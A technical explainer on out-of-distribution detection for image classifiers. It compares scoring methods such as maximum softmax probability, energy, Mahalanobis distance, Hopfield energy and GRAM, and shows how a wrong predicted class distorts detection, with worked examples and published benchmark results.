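# Out-of-distribution detection without relying on the predicted class

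## The detection task and the ways a score can use the predicted class

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a trained model is in-distribution (ID), meaning that it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data. The task matters because a classifier can only predict classes it was trained on. For example, a classifier trained to identify dog breeds will return a breed for a photograph of an aeroplane, possibly with high confidence. A detector is meant to flag the photograph before anyone acts on that prediction.

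The term "out-of-distribution detection" is fairly recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces it to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also showed that a classifier's ordinary output can be used for detection. This suggests that a separate model of p(x), the probability density of the inputs, is not strictly necessary. Much of the later work followed this approach. It lets any trained classifier serve as a detector without training another model, but it also means that a mistake in the predicted class can lead to a mistake in detection.

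### Inputs, thresholds and error rates

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class the classifier never learned, as the aeroplane does. Under covariate shift, the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed, as in a pencil drawing of a beagle. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "OOD detection" only for semantic shift. They describe this as the mainstream usage, although wider definitions exist. Under their definition, the classifier should label the beagle drawing correctly, and rejecting it would be an error.

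Researchers also separate near OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far ones, which hardly do. For the dog classifier, a wolf is near and an aeroplane is far. The boundary is a convention that varies between papers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as its far test. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) measured the distances between datasets and put SVHN in a middle group, and textures and photographs of places in the far group. Both papers treat CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, as near. Two results for "far OOD" may therefore come from tests of different difficulty.

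A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold δ. It accepts the input as ID if s(x) ≥ δ and rejects it otherwise. It can wrongly reject an ID input or accept an OOD one, and moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Developers usually have no OOD inputs when they set δ, so they use ID data alone and typically choose the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

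Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. For example, if a detector with an FPR95 of 33% is given a thousand photographs, ten of which show no dog, it will reject about fifty of the dog photographs and about seven of the other ten, so most of its rejections will be wrong.

### From features to a score

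A classifying network has two parts that matter here. An encoder, which comprises every layer but the last, turns the image into a vector z, the features. The last layer multiplies z by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, f = Wz + b. The entries of f are the logits, one per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

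Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and this is the predicted class. Three common scores follow directly:

- maximum softmax probability (MSP) = maxᵢ pᵢ
- maximum logit = maxᵢ fᵢ
- energy score = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

MSP, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the softmax probability of the predicted class. This probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class received an average probability of 91%. Detection still worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because it depends on the order of the scores rather than their absolute level, and real digits tended to score higher than noise.

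MSP ranks images less reliably when many classes look alike. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an ordinary ID image may get a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine and the probability spreads over several similar classes. They proposed using the maximum logit instead. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are fairly distinct, this made little difference (an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%). With Places365, a large set of scene photographs, as the ID data, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from OOD images that are easy to detect. The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on Places69, which consists of scene categories missing from Places365. The FPR95 on Places69 did not improve.

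Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum with a sum over all classes. They define the energy as the negative of the formula above, so OOD inputs should have high energy, and they flip the sign for detection. They argue that standard training lowers the energy of the training data, which links the score to the density of the inputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers, the FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but the AUROC fell by about a point.

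A short identity, which the same paper derives, connects the three scores:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. The invented logits below show this effect for a classifier with three breeds: boxer, bullmastiff and poodle.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
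|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photograph of a boxer | 9, 5, 3 | 0.98 | 9 | 9.02 |
| A dog that could be a boxer or a bullmastiff | 8, 8, 3 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.70 |
| An aeroplane | 4, 0, −2 | 0.98 | 4 | 4.02 |

Each of the aeroplane's logits is five lower than the boxer's corresponding logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two inputs have the same MSP. The ambiguous dog has a lower MSP than the aeroplane, so any MSP threshold that accepts both dogs also accepts the aeroplane. The maximum logit and the energy score rank all three inputs correctly.

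The identity suggests that the energy score succeeds because it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, and not because it chooses no class. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number, whose MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99 and whose energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. These values imply maximum logits of about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit separates this pair just as well. In general, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, and by almost nothing when one class dominates.

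Generalised entropy does the opposite, summing over classes but starting from the softmax probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, multiply each probability by one minus itself, raise the product to a power between 0 and 1, and sum the results. The score is the negative of this sum, so it is highest when one class has all the probability. A small power makes the score sensitive to slight departures from that state. With hundreds of classes, random variation among the smallest probabilities can dominate the sum, so only the largest probabilities are included. The paper reports an average gain in AUROC of at least 3.5% over other post-hoc detectors across six ImageNet classifiers. Generalised entropy would still give the boxer and the aeroplane in the table the same score, because their softmax probabilities are identical.

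Combining the classes while keeping the score's input the same helped only slightly in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, which offers a fairly clean comparison because it reports both MSP and ordinary softmax entropy for six sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Entropy did better every time, by 0.15 to 0.24 points of AUROC on near-OOD inputs and 0.24 to 0.54 points on far-OOD inputs. The training method mattered far more, with entropy's far-OOD AUROC ranging from 87.6% to 94.9%. On some training runs, the standard classifier labeled house numbers with high confidence, and in such cases entropy provides no more useful information than MSP.

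### Classification by comparing images with text

Many recent detectors build on CLIP, a vision-language model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Within each batch of pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of images and texts that belong together and lowers that of mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "A photo of a boxer.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt, scales it by a learned temperature, which sets how sharply the softmax separates the classes, and applies softmax.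 The text vectors serve as the weight matrix W of an ordinary classifier, but the task requires no labelled training images. The wording of the prompts affects the results. "Boxer" alone could also mean an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that a prompt such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." helps.

For such a model, OOD can no longer sensibly mean absent from the training data, because CLIP may well have been trained on thousands of images of aeroplanes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names. If the user lists only dog breeds, an image of an aeroplane is OOD, but it stops being OOD once the user adds "aeroplane". The scaled similarities serve as logits, so all the scores above still apply. Some detectors also add text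 to represent what is not in-distribution.

### Four degrees of dependence

The scores differ in how much they depend on the predicted class. To test for this dependence, we can keep the input, the network and all its outputs fixed, change which class counts as the predicted one, and check whether the score must change. If the predicted class for the aeroplane in the table were bullmastiff instead of boxer, a score equal to the predicted class's softmax probability would drop from 0.98 to 0.02, and one equal to its logit would drop from 4 to 0. The energy score would stay at 4.02 because its formula doesn't use the predicted class.

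The test differs from renaming the classes. If the boxer and the bullmastiff swap logits, the largest logit keeps the same value, so MSP does not change. Liu and colleagues require generalised entropy to treat all class labels equally, but MSP also meets that requirement. Equal treatment of the labels therefore cannot show whether a score depends on the predicted class. A score depends on it if the calculation picks out that class and uses a quantity that belongs to it.

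Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier clean up the features before scoring by keeping only the directions in which the training features vary most. One version finds these directions from all the training data together. Another finds them separately for each class and applies the set for the predicted class. A change in the predicted class therefore changes the directions used in the second version but not the first. When two classes are nearly tied, such a change can make the second version's score jump, because the two sets of directions may have little in common. MSP barely changes in this case because the two classes have almost equal probabilities.

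| Degree of dependence | Example | Must the score change with the winner? | What it still takes from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selected score | MSP | Yes | Features, logits and the choice of class |
| Pooled score | Energy score | No | Features and logits |
| Class-agnostic score on features trained with labels | Distance to the nearest training features, whatever their class | No | Features |
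| Detector that uses neither the classifier nor its labels | Density model fitted to unlabelled images | No | Nothing |

The literature more often divides detectors by which part of the network they use, and that division does not match this one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature-based from logit-based methods. Its main feature-based example is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of each class, allowing for the spread of the data, and keeps the smallest distance. This score does not use the logits, but it needs labels to compute the centres, and it selects the class with the nearest centre, which need not be the class the classifier predicts. It belongs in the first row because it still depends on selecting a class and can select the wrong one. The energy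 score is logit-based but belongs in the second row.

The rows are also not ordered from worse to better. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, MSP and generalised entropy were the best scores for detecting misclassified ID inputs. Under strong shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did best on convolutional networks, and still others did best on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

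A score that does not depend on the predicted class may still depend heavily on the classifier. The energy score is computed from the logits, which are computed from the features, and training shaped those features to tell the given classes apart. If ears and coat are enough to separate the breeds, training does not push the network to represent wings. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the picture happens to contain whatever distinguishes cats from dogs. In a small experiment of this type, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it with dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. That score does select a class, but selecting a better one would not have helped, because where the features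 of ID and OOD inputs coincide, every score computed from them fails, including one that makes no reference to classes.

Only the method in the last row of the table avoids this problem, because a density model fitted to unlabelled images is unaffected by the classifier's mistakes. In principle, it also measures the right quantity, which is how probable an input is under the training distribution. But Li and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to ID ones.

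## How a wrong class prediction produces a wrong detection score

A classifier's prediction is always wrong for an OOD input, and for an ID input it may be right, barely right or wrong. The effect on detection depends on how the score uses the prediction. An ambiguous ID input can score low because similar classes split the probability. An OOD input can score high because it has the features that separate one trained class from the others. A detector that uses the predicted class to look up stored statistics compares the input with the wrong statistics when the prediction is wrong. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other two.

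### Ambiguous ID inputs

If ŷ is the predicted class, dividing the numerator and the denominator of its softmax probability by exp(f_ŷ) gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠ŷ} exp(−(f_ŷ − fⱼ)))

If k classes tie for the largest logit and the other logits are much smaller, MSP is about 1/k. A photograph that could equally well show any of five terrier breeds gets an MSP of about 0.2, even if it obviously shows a terrier.

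An in-distribution input can get a low detection score even when its predicted class is correct. If a classifier gives an image of a boxer a probability of 0.51 for boxer and 0.49 for bullmastiff, the label is correct, but many OOD inputs will still score higher. The ambiguity lowers the score and also makes a misclassification more likely, so low scores and misclassifications tend to occur together without one causing the other.

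Images with several objects are ambiguous in a similar way. Li and colleagues took ImageNet images to which human annotators had given more than one label and compared them with images from classes outside ImageNet. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Hendrycks and colleagues isolated the effect of softmax on detection. They trained a classifier on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, to judge each class separately, so that "dog" and "sofa" could both apply to one photograph. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90.3%. Applying softmax to the same logits to obtain an MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6%. Since nothing else had changed, the drop came from making the classes compete.

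The same competition occurs within a single image when a network labels every pixel of a street scene. Along the edge between a road and a pavement, the probability of one class falls as the other's rises, so MSP drops even though neither surface is unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues observed many false alarms along such edges, and fewer with the maximum logit. They suggest that the largest logit may stay about the same as the top class changes from one to the other. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, MSP flagged 33.7% of the ordinary pixels in their simulated street scenes and the maximum logit flagged 26.5%. On real driving images, the figures were 24.5% and 14.0%. These figures cover whole images and not just the edges, so the steadier logit at edges is only a possible explanation for the gains.

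### OOD inputs with the features of a trained class

The opposite error occurs when the largest logit of an OOD input lies far above the others. If wᵢ is the row of the weight matrix for class i, the gap between two logits is

fᵢ − fⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + bᵢ − bⱼ

A change in the features affects the softmax probabilities only if it has a component along one of the differences wᵢ − wⱼ. For K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 directions. A ten-class classifier with 512 features, the number in ResNet-18, therefore has at least 503 directions in which the features can change without affecting the probabilities. Much of the difference between an aeroplane and a dog may lie in those directions, so an aeroplane can still get an MSP close to 1.

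The logits depend on at most K directions, so the maximum logit and the energy score can use at most one direction that softmax ignores, the one that carries the overall level of the logits. But an OOD input with strong boxer features can also have a high overall level. The invented logits below show how much this extra information helps.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
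| ID, ambiguous between two classes | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |
| OOD, moderate match with one class | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 6 | 6.00 |
| OOD, good match with one class | 8.5, 0, 0 | above 0.999 | 8.5 | 8.50 |
| OOD, strong match with one class | 9, 0, 0 | above 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 |

A good score would be highest for the input in the top row, but none of the three scores ranks it first. MSP ranks it last. The maximum logit ranks it above the moderate match, and the energy score also ranks it above the good match, because two tied classes add log 2, or about 0.69, to the largest logit. Pooling the logits can add no more than that here, so the strong match still scores higher.

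A score that gave more weight to the smaller logits could still rank the ambiguous input first. The plain average does, giving it 5.33 and the strong match 3. But in multi-label tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the average had an AUROC of 55.5% on MS-COCO and 47.9% on PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset of the same type. The maximum logit reached 90.9% on PASCAL VOC. No formula that uses only the logits can separate the strong match from a clear photograph of an ID class if both have logits of 9, 0, 0.

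### Confident errors on surgical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) documented confident errors of this type in *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of benchmarks for medical images. They trained a classifier to name the surgical instrument in video frames from human gallbladder operations, with a "No-Instrument" class for frames without one. When the classifier predicted "Grasper" for ID frames, the mean softmax probability of that class was 79.07%. They then gave it frames from EndoSeg18, which shows robotic instruments during kidney operations on pigs. For the EndoSeg18 frames it predicted as "Grasper", the mean rose to 94.04%.

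Most EndoSeg18 frames had features close to those of the Grasper class. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use this label for instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. Detectors based on its probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of 33.71% on EndoSeg18, so an OOD frame received a higher confidence score than an ID frame about two times in three. The EndoSeg18 frames differ from the ID frames in species, organ and equipment as well as instruments, so the result does not show how much of the confidence came from the instruments alone.

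Reversing the score would raise an AUROC this far below 50%, but it would make detection worse elsewhere. On a benchmark of cell images, MSP separated far-OOD inputs in the usual direction, with an AUROC of 80.91%. Keeping the level of the logits did not help with the surgical frames either. Averaged over the three near-OOD datasets for that classifier, the AUROC was 50.16% for MSP and about 40.2% for both the maximum logit and the energy score. This would be expected if many OOD frames had high logits as well as large gaps, like the last row of the table.

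The classifier can also be confident on an OOD image when its label is arguably correct. It scored its "No-Instrument" predictions higher on photographs of polyps inside the bowel than on ID frames. Most people would agree that a polyp is not an instrument, so better classification would not fix this detection error. The images are OOD because they come from a different procedure and organ, and there is little need to represent either to classify instruments.

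### Scores read from the predicted class's reference

High logits on OOD inputs were part of the motivation for Simplified Hopfield Energy, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization with Modern Hopfield Energy* introduced. The name comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns and retrieve the one that best matches an input. The detector stores one vector per class, the mean m_c of the training features for class c. At test time it makes two calculations:

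1. ŷ = argmax_c f_c, which finds the predicted class from the logits
2. s(x) = m_ŷ · z, the inner product of the input's features with that class's mean

The full Hopfield energy uses the individual training features of each class instead of their mean. With the sign set so that ID inputs score higher, it is β⁻¹ log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·z), summed over the stored features xᵢ of the predicted class. A larger β gives the best-matching features more influence. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) shows that as β approaches zero, and after subtracting a term for class size, this expression becomes the average of the inner products, which equals the inner product with the mean. This simpler version loses detail, but *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) reports that it detects OOD inputs better than the full version.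 Both versions start by selecting the predicted class.

The classifier's predictions also affect the stored means. The implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she* averages only the training inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and stops with an error if a class has none. If the classifier gets most bullmastiffs wrong, the bullmastiff mean is computed from the few it gets right, which may be unusually easy examples. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund note that Simplified Hopfield Energy has weaker results than other feature-based distance scores when the training labels contain errors. They attribute this to the restriction to correctly labelled inputs and to the reduction of each class to a mean.

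In an invented example, a classifier has two features and predicts boxer if the first is larger and bullmastiff if the second is larger. The stored means are (6, 2) for boxers and (2, 3) for bullmastiffs. The classifier mislabels one dog of each breed.

| Dog | Features | Predicted class | Score from the predicted class | Score from the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 3, 4 | Bullmastiff | 18 | 26 |
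| Bullmastiff | 4, 3 | Boxer | 30 | 17 |

The wrong prediction lowers the boxer's score by 8 and raises the bullmastiff's by 13. With a threshold of 20, the error makes the detector reject the boxer and accept the bullmastiff. Whether the score rises or falls depends partly on the lengths of the stored means, because a longer vector gives a larger inner product and the boxer mean is the longer of the two.

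An OOD input has no true class, but its score still depends on which class the model predicts. An aeroplane with features (3.1, 3) would be classified as a boxer and score 24.6. With features (3, 3.1), it would be classified as a bullmastiff and score 15.3, so an almost invisible change in the image could determine whether the detector accepts it.

Comparing the input with the stored features of every class would remove the need to select a class by prediction. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting* does this, and reports that the comparison adds only 7.5% to the time of a forward pass through a ResNet-18 with 50,000 stored ID patterns and 50,000 outliers. Its method also trains the network on those outliers, so we can't use its better detection results to measure how much relying on the predicted class had hurt detection.

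### When the same quantity selects the class and supplies the score

MSP also belongs to the predicted class, but a wrong prediction cannot lower it in the way that it lowers the boxer's score above. MSP is the maximum of a quantity g_c that the detector computes for each class. If y is the true class of an ID input, then

s(x) = max_c g_c(x) ≥ g_y(x)

For example, if a classifier gives an image of a boxer a probability of 0.55 for bullmastiff and 0.44 for boxer, the MSP is 0.55. Correcting the label and using the boxer probability instead would lower the score to 0.44. Misclassified ID inputs often have a low MSP because the probabilities sum to one, so if the true class has 0.44, no other class can have more than 0.56. The maximum logit is likewise at least as high as the true class's logit, but logits have no fixed sum.

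A maximum can be a disadvantage for OOD inputs, because an input that matches any one class well gets a high score. The inequality protects ID inputs from a wrong selection but does not prevent OOD inputs from being accepted.

Simplified Hopfield Energy lacks this protection because it selects the class from the logits but computes the score from the stored class means. Taking the largest inner product over all the class means would restore the inequality, so no dog could score below the value for its own class. In the example, the boxer would then score 26 and the bullmastiff 30, although the bullmastiff's largest inner product would still be with the boxer mean.

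#### Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score is a maximum of this type. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a separate mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is

s(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class. The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training features vary little. The published procedure first finds the nearest class, then changes the image slightly to bring it closer to that class, and finally takes the maximum over all classes for the altered image. It repeats these steps at several layers of the network and combines the results. The choice of class thus affects how the image changes, but it does not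 fix which class supplies the final score.

Expanding the squared distance shows why the nearest class need not be the predicted one:

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so the last two determine which class is nearest. They amount to a second linear classifier on the same features, with weights calculated from the class means instead of learned in training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that classifying images by this distance works about as well as softmax or better. Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images, and these two may well disagree on ambiguous ones.

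Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress this separation from the predicted class in their study of wrong training labels. The class means still require labels, but a large training set with label errors gave better Mahalanobis scores than a small set with clean labels, presumably because more data made the estimates more accurate. The covariance matrix can be a greater obstacle. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 classes, numerical problems with the matrix prevented them from getting usable scores.

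#### KL matching

KL matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed alongside the maximum logit, looks for the nearest class among softmax outputs. It starts from the observation that a classifier is typically confident about some classes and hesitant about others. For each class k, the detector averages the softmax outputs of all validation inputs that the classifier predicts as k. The result is a template d_k, and the score is

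s(x) = −min_k Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / d_{k,i})

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the input's probabilities equal the template and grows as they move apart. The method needs no validation labels, so a misclassified validation input enters the template of the wrong class. At test time, however, the detector can choose any template, not just the one for the predicted class.

Suppose boxers and bullmastiffs are hard to tell apart, with templates (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.35, 0.60, 0.05), and the third class is distinct. The ambiguous input with logits 8, 8, 0 has a divergence of 0.09 from each of these templates. The OOD inputs with logits 6, 0, 0 and 9, 0, 0 have divergences of 0.48 and 0.51 from the nearest template. KL matching ranks both pairs correctly, including the one on which the energy score fails, because the boxer and bullmastiff templates already split most of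 the probability between the two breeds. However, an unusually clear photograph of a boxer with the same softmax probabilities as one of the OOD inputs would get the same score as that input.

In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, KL matching averaged an AUROC of 88.7% with ImageNet as the ID data, compared with 87.2% for the maximum logit. The two methods tied at 85.8% with Places365. The researchers preferred the maximum logit because it needs no additional data.

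#### How much the choice of class explains

The surgical benchmark includes Simplified Hopfield Energy, which uses the predicted class, and the Mahalanobis score, which uses the nearest class. On the near-OOD datasets, Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 50.34% for Simplified Hopfield Energy and 76.48% for the Mahalanobis score. Both scores used the same trained classifier, so the way they choose a class might explain the difference, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

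On these images, the Mahalanobis score's advantage more likely comes from its sensitivity to directions in which the training data hardly vary than from a better choice of class. The Residual score, which chooses no class and measures only the part of the features that lies in those directions, reached 76.99%. The distance to the nearest training features, which also ignores class, reached only 55.44%. The Mahalanobis score, like Residual, gives great weight to those directions, partly through the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class.

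## How far detection worsens on misclassified inputs

Comparing one detector's performance on correctly classified and misclassified ID test inputs measures the effect of a wrong prediction more directly than comparing different detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues introduced this split in their study of wrong training labels, and Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) later applied it to 56 ImageNet classifiers in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. In the later study, the AUROC of MSP was 23 points lower for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. The difference was 5 points for a nearest-neighbour score and practically zero for GRAM, although GRAM compares each input with statistics of its predicted class.

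### The split AUROC

An ordinary AUROC compares all ID inputs with the OOD inputs. The split version compares the same OOD inputs first with only the correctly classified ID inputs (A_c), then with only the misclassified ones (A_m). A third AUROC leaves out the OOD inputs and gives the probability that a correctly classified ID input scores higher than a misclassified one. It is a common measure of failure detection, which means finding the classifier's mistakes. The split treats misclassified ID inputs as inputs that a detector should accept, which is open to debate.

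Together with the classifier's accuracy a, the two values determine the overall AUROC. Suppose we draw one ID input and one OOD input at random. With probability a, the classifier labels the ID input correctly, and that input then outscores the OOD input with probability A_c. With probability 1 − a, the label is wrong and the probability of outscoring the OOD input is A_m. Adding the two cases gives

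AUROC = a·A_c + (1 − a)·A_m

This identity is exact for one classifier and one set of OOD inputs, whatever the score distribution. It shows two reasons why a less accurate classifier can have a lower AUROC. The classifier gets a larger share of the ID inputs wrong, which gives A_m more weight, and its A_c and A_m may themselves be lower. If A_c and A_m stay fixed, each percentage point of accuracy changes the AUROC by a hundredth of the difference between them.

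FPR95 has no such formula, because its threshold depends on both groups together. But the classifier's accuracy limits the share of misclassified inputs a detector can reject at that threshold. Suppose the classifier gets 23.81% of the ID inputs wrong and the detector rejects 5% of all ID inputs. The detector can then reject at most 21% of the misclassified inputs (5/23.81), so the threshold must be low enough to accept at least 79% of them. If these inputs have low scores, the same threshold will also accept many OOD inputs.

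### Results for 56 ImageNet classifiers

Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, so that the classifiers differed only in how they were trained. Some had ordinary training. Others learned from heavily altered images, from images designed to mislead them (adversarial training), or from unlabelled images before the final layer was fitted with labels. A further group used training recipes intended to maximise accuracy. None was trained for OOD detection. Accuracy ranged from 54.55% to 80.92%.

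The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every classifier. Their eight OOD datasets were two near sets, three far sets, two "extreme" sets (handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing), and a synthetic set that imitates problems such as sensor failures. They used held-out ID and OOD images to tune any detector that had adjustable settings. The table gives their results for three detectors, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from these results using the identity.

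| Score | Correct vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified | Overall, at 76.19% accuracy | Overall, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

These two columns are only an illustration. The original ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.19%, and the 60% is hypothetical. The published values summarise many classifiers and OOD datasets, and a real classifier with 60% accuracy would probably have different values of A_c and A_m. Even so, the 87.9% for nearest neighbours is very close to the study's overall figure of 87.93%.

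MSP is the best of the three scores on correctly classified inputs. If the values in the table stayed fixed, its overall AUROC would pass that of nearest neighbours at a classifier accuracy above 91%, and that of GRAM above 95%. None of the 56 classifiers is close to these accuracies, but CIFAR-10 classifiers often are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that A_m hardly affects the overall AUROC on such easy datasets, so a detector can look strong there even if it performs badly on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

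The nearest-neighbour distance ignores class, so that score's gap of 5 points can't come from the predicted class. A more likely explanation is that misclassified images tend to be unusual examples of their class, with features further from the training data. Some of MSP's gap of 23 points may have the same cause, but we can't subtract 5 from 23 to find the rest, because the two scores use different information. The rest of the gap arises because MSP usually gives mistakes lower scores than correctly classified inputs (its AUROC for failure detection is 84.75%), which brings them closer to the scores of OOD inputs.

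The gap averaged about 10 points across all 21 detectors and was largest for those that compute their score directly from the classifier's output. Despite this gap, detectors that ranked high on correctly classified inputs generally also ranked high on misclassified ones (the rank correlation between A_c and A_m was 0.87).

#### Detection and accuracy

A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to its detection performance. Over the whole range of accuracies, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. It was 0.38 for classifiers with accuracy up to 76.19%, that of the original ResNet-50, and −0.08 for more accurate ones.

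The average AUROC over all detectors and OOD datasets was about 71% for the least accurate classifier, which was adversarially trained, 88.9% for an ordinarily trained classifier with 75.9% accuracy, and 74.3% for the most accurate classifier. Two training recipes from the image-model library timm produced classifiers with nearly the same accuracy (80.15% and 79.86%), but their average AUROCs were 75.7% and 86.7%.

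The changing share of mistakes explains little of this pattern. Under the identity, raising accuracy from 54.55% to 75.9% with a constant gap of 10 points between A_c and A_m would raise the AUROC by about 2 points, but the actual difference was about 18. The share of mistakes cannot explain the fall, because making fewer mistakes can only raise the AUROC as long as A_c is higher than A_m. At least one of the two values must therefore have dropped. Krumpl and colleagues found that both rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so that ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

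A small gap can accompany worse detection overall. The gap almost disappeared for classifiers trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. But these classifiers separated both correctly classified and misclassified inputs from OOD inputs less well than the ordinarily trained classifier did, and their average AUROCs were lower, at 84.1% for MixUp and 79.7% for CutMix.

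The training methods also affected the detectors differently. MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose towards the baseline, while nearest neighbours improved only modestly. Beyond the baseline, GRAM hardly declined, but several detectors that modify the features before computing an energy score declined sharply. The particular combination of classifier and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either alone. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%.

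### GRAM and the predicted class

GRAM comes from Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. Each layer of a convolutional network has a number of channels, and each channel responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If F is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the layer's Gram matrix is

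G = FFᵀ

The matrix entry for two channels is large when both respond strongly at the same positions. It does not record where those positions are, so the matrix describes textures and patterns more than the image's layout. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions by raising each response to the power p before multiplying and taking the pth root afterwards, for p up to 10. A higher p gives strong responses more influence.

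The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, it collects the training images that the classifier predicts as that class and records the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry.
2. For a test image, it finds the predicted class and looks up that class's ranges.
3. An entry within its range adds nothing. An entry outside adds its distance from the nearer limit, divided by the absolute value of that limit.
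4. It sums these deviations within each layer, divides each layer's sum by the average for validation images, and adds the results over all layers.

The negated total can serve as the detection score. A layer with 64 channels has 2,080 distinct Gram entries, or 20,800 for all ten powers. To save time, Sastry and Oore used the sum of each row instead. This left 640 values and changed their results by less than 0.5%.

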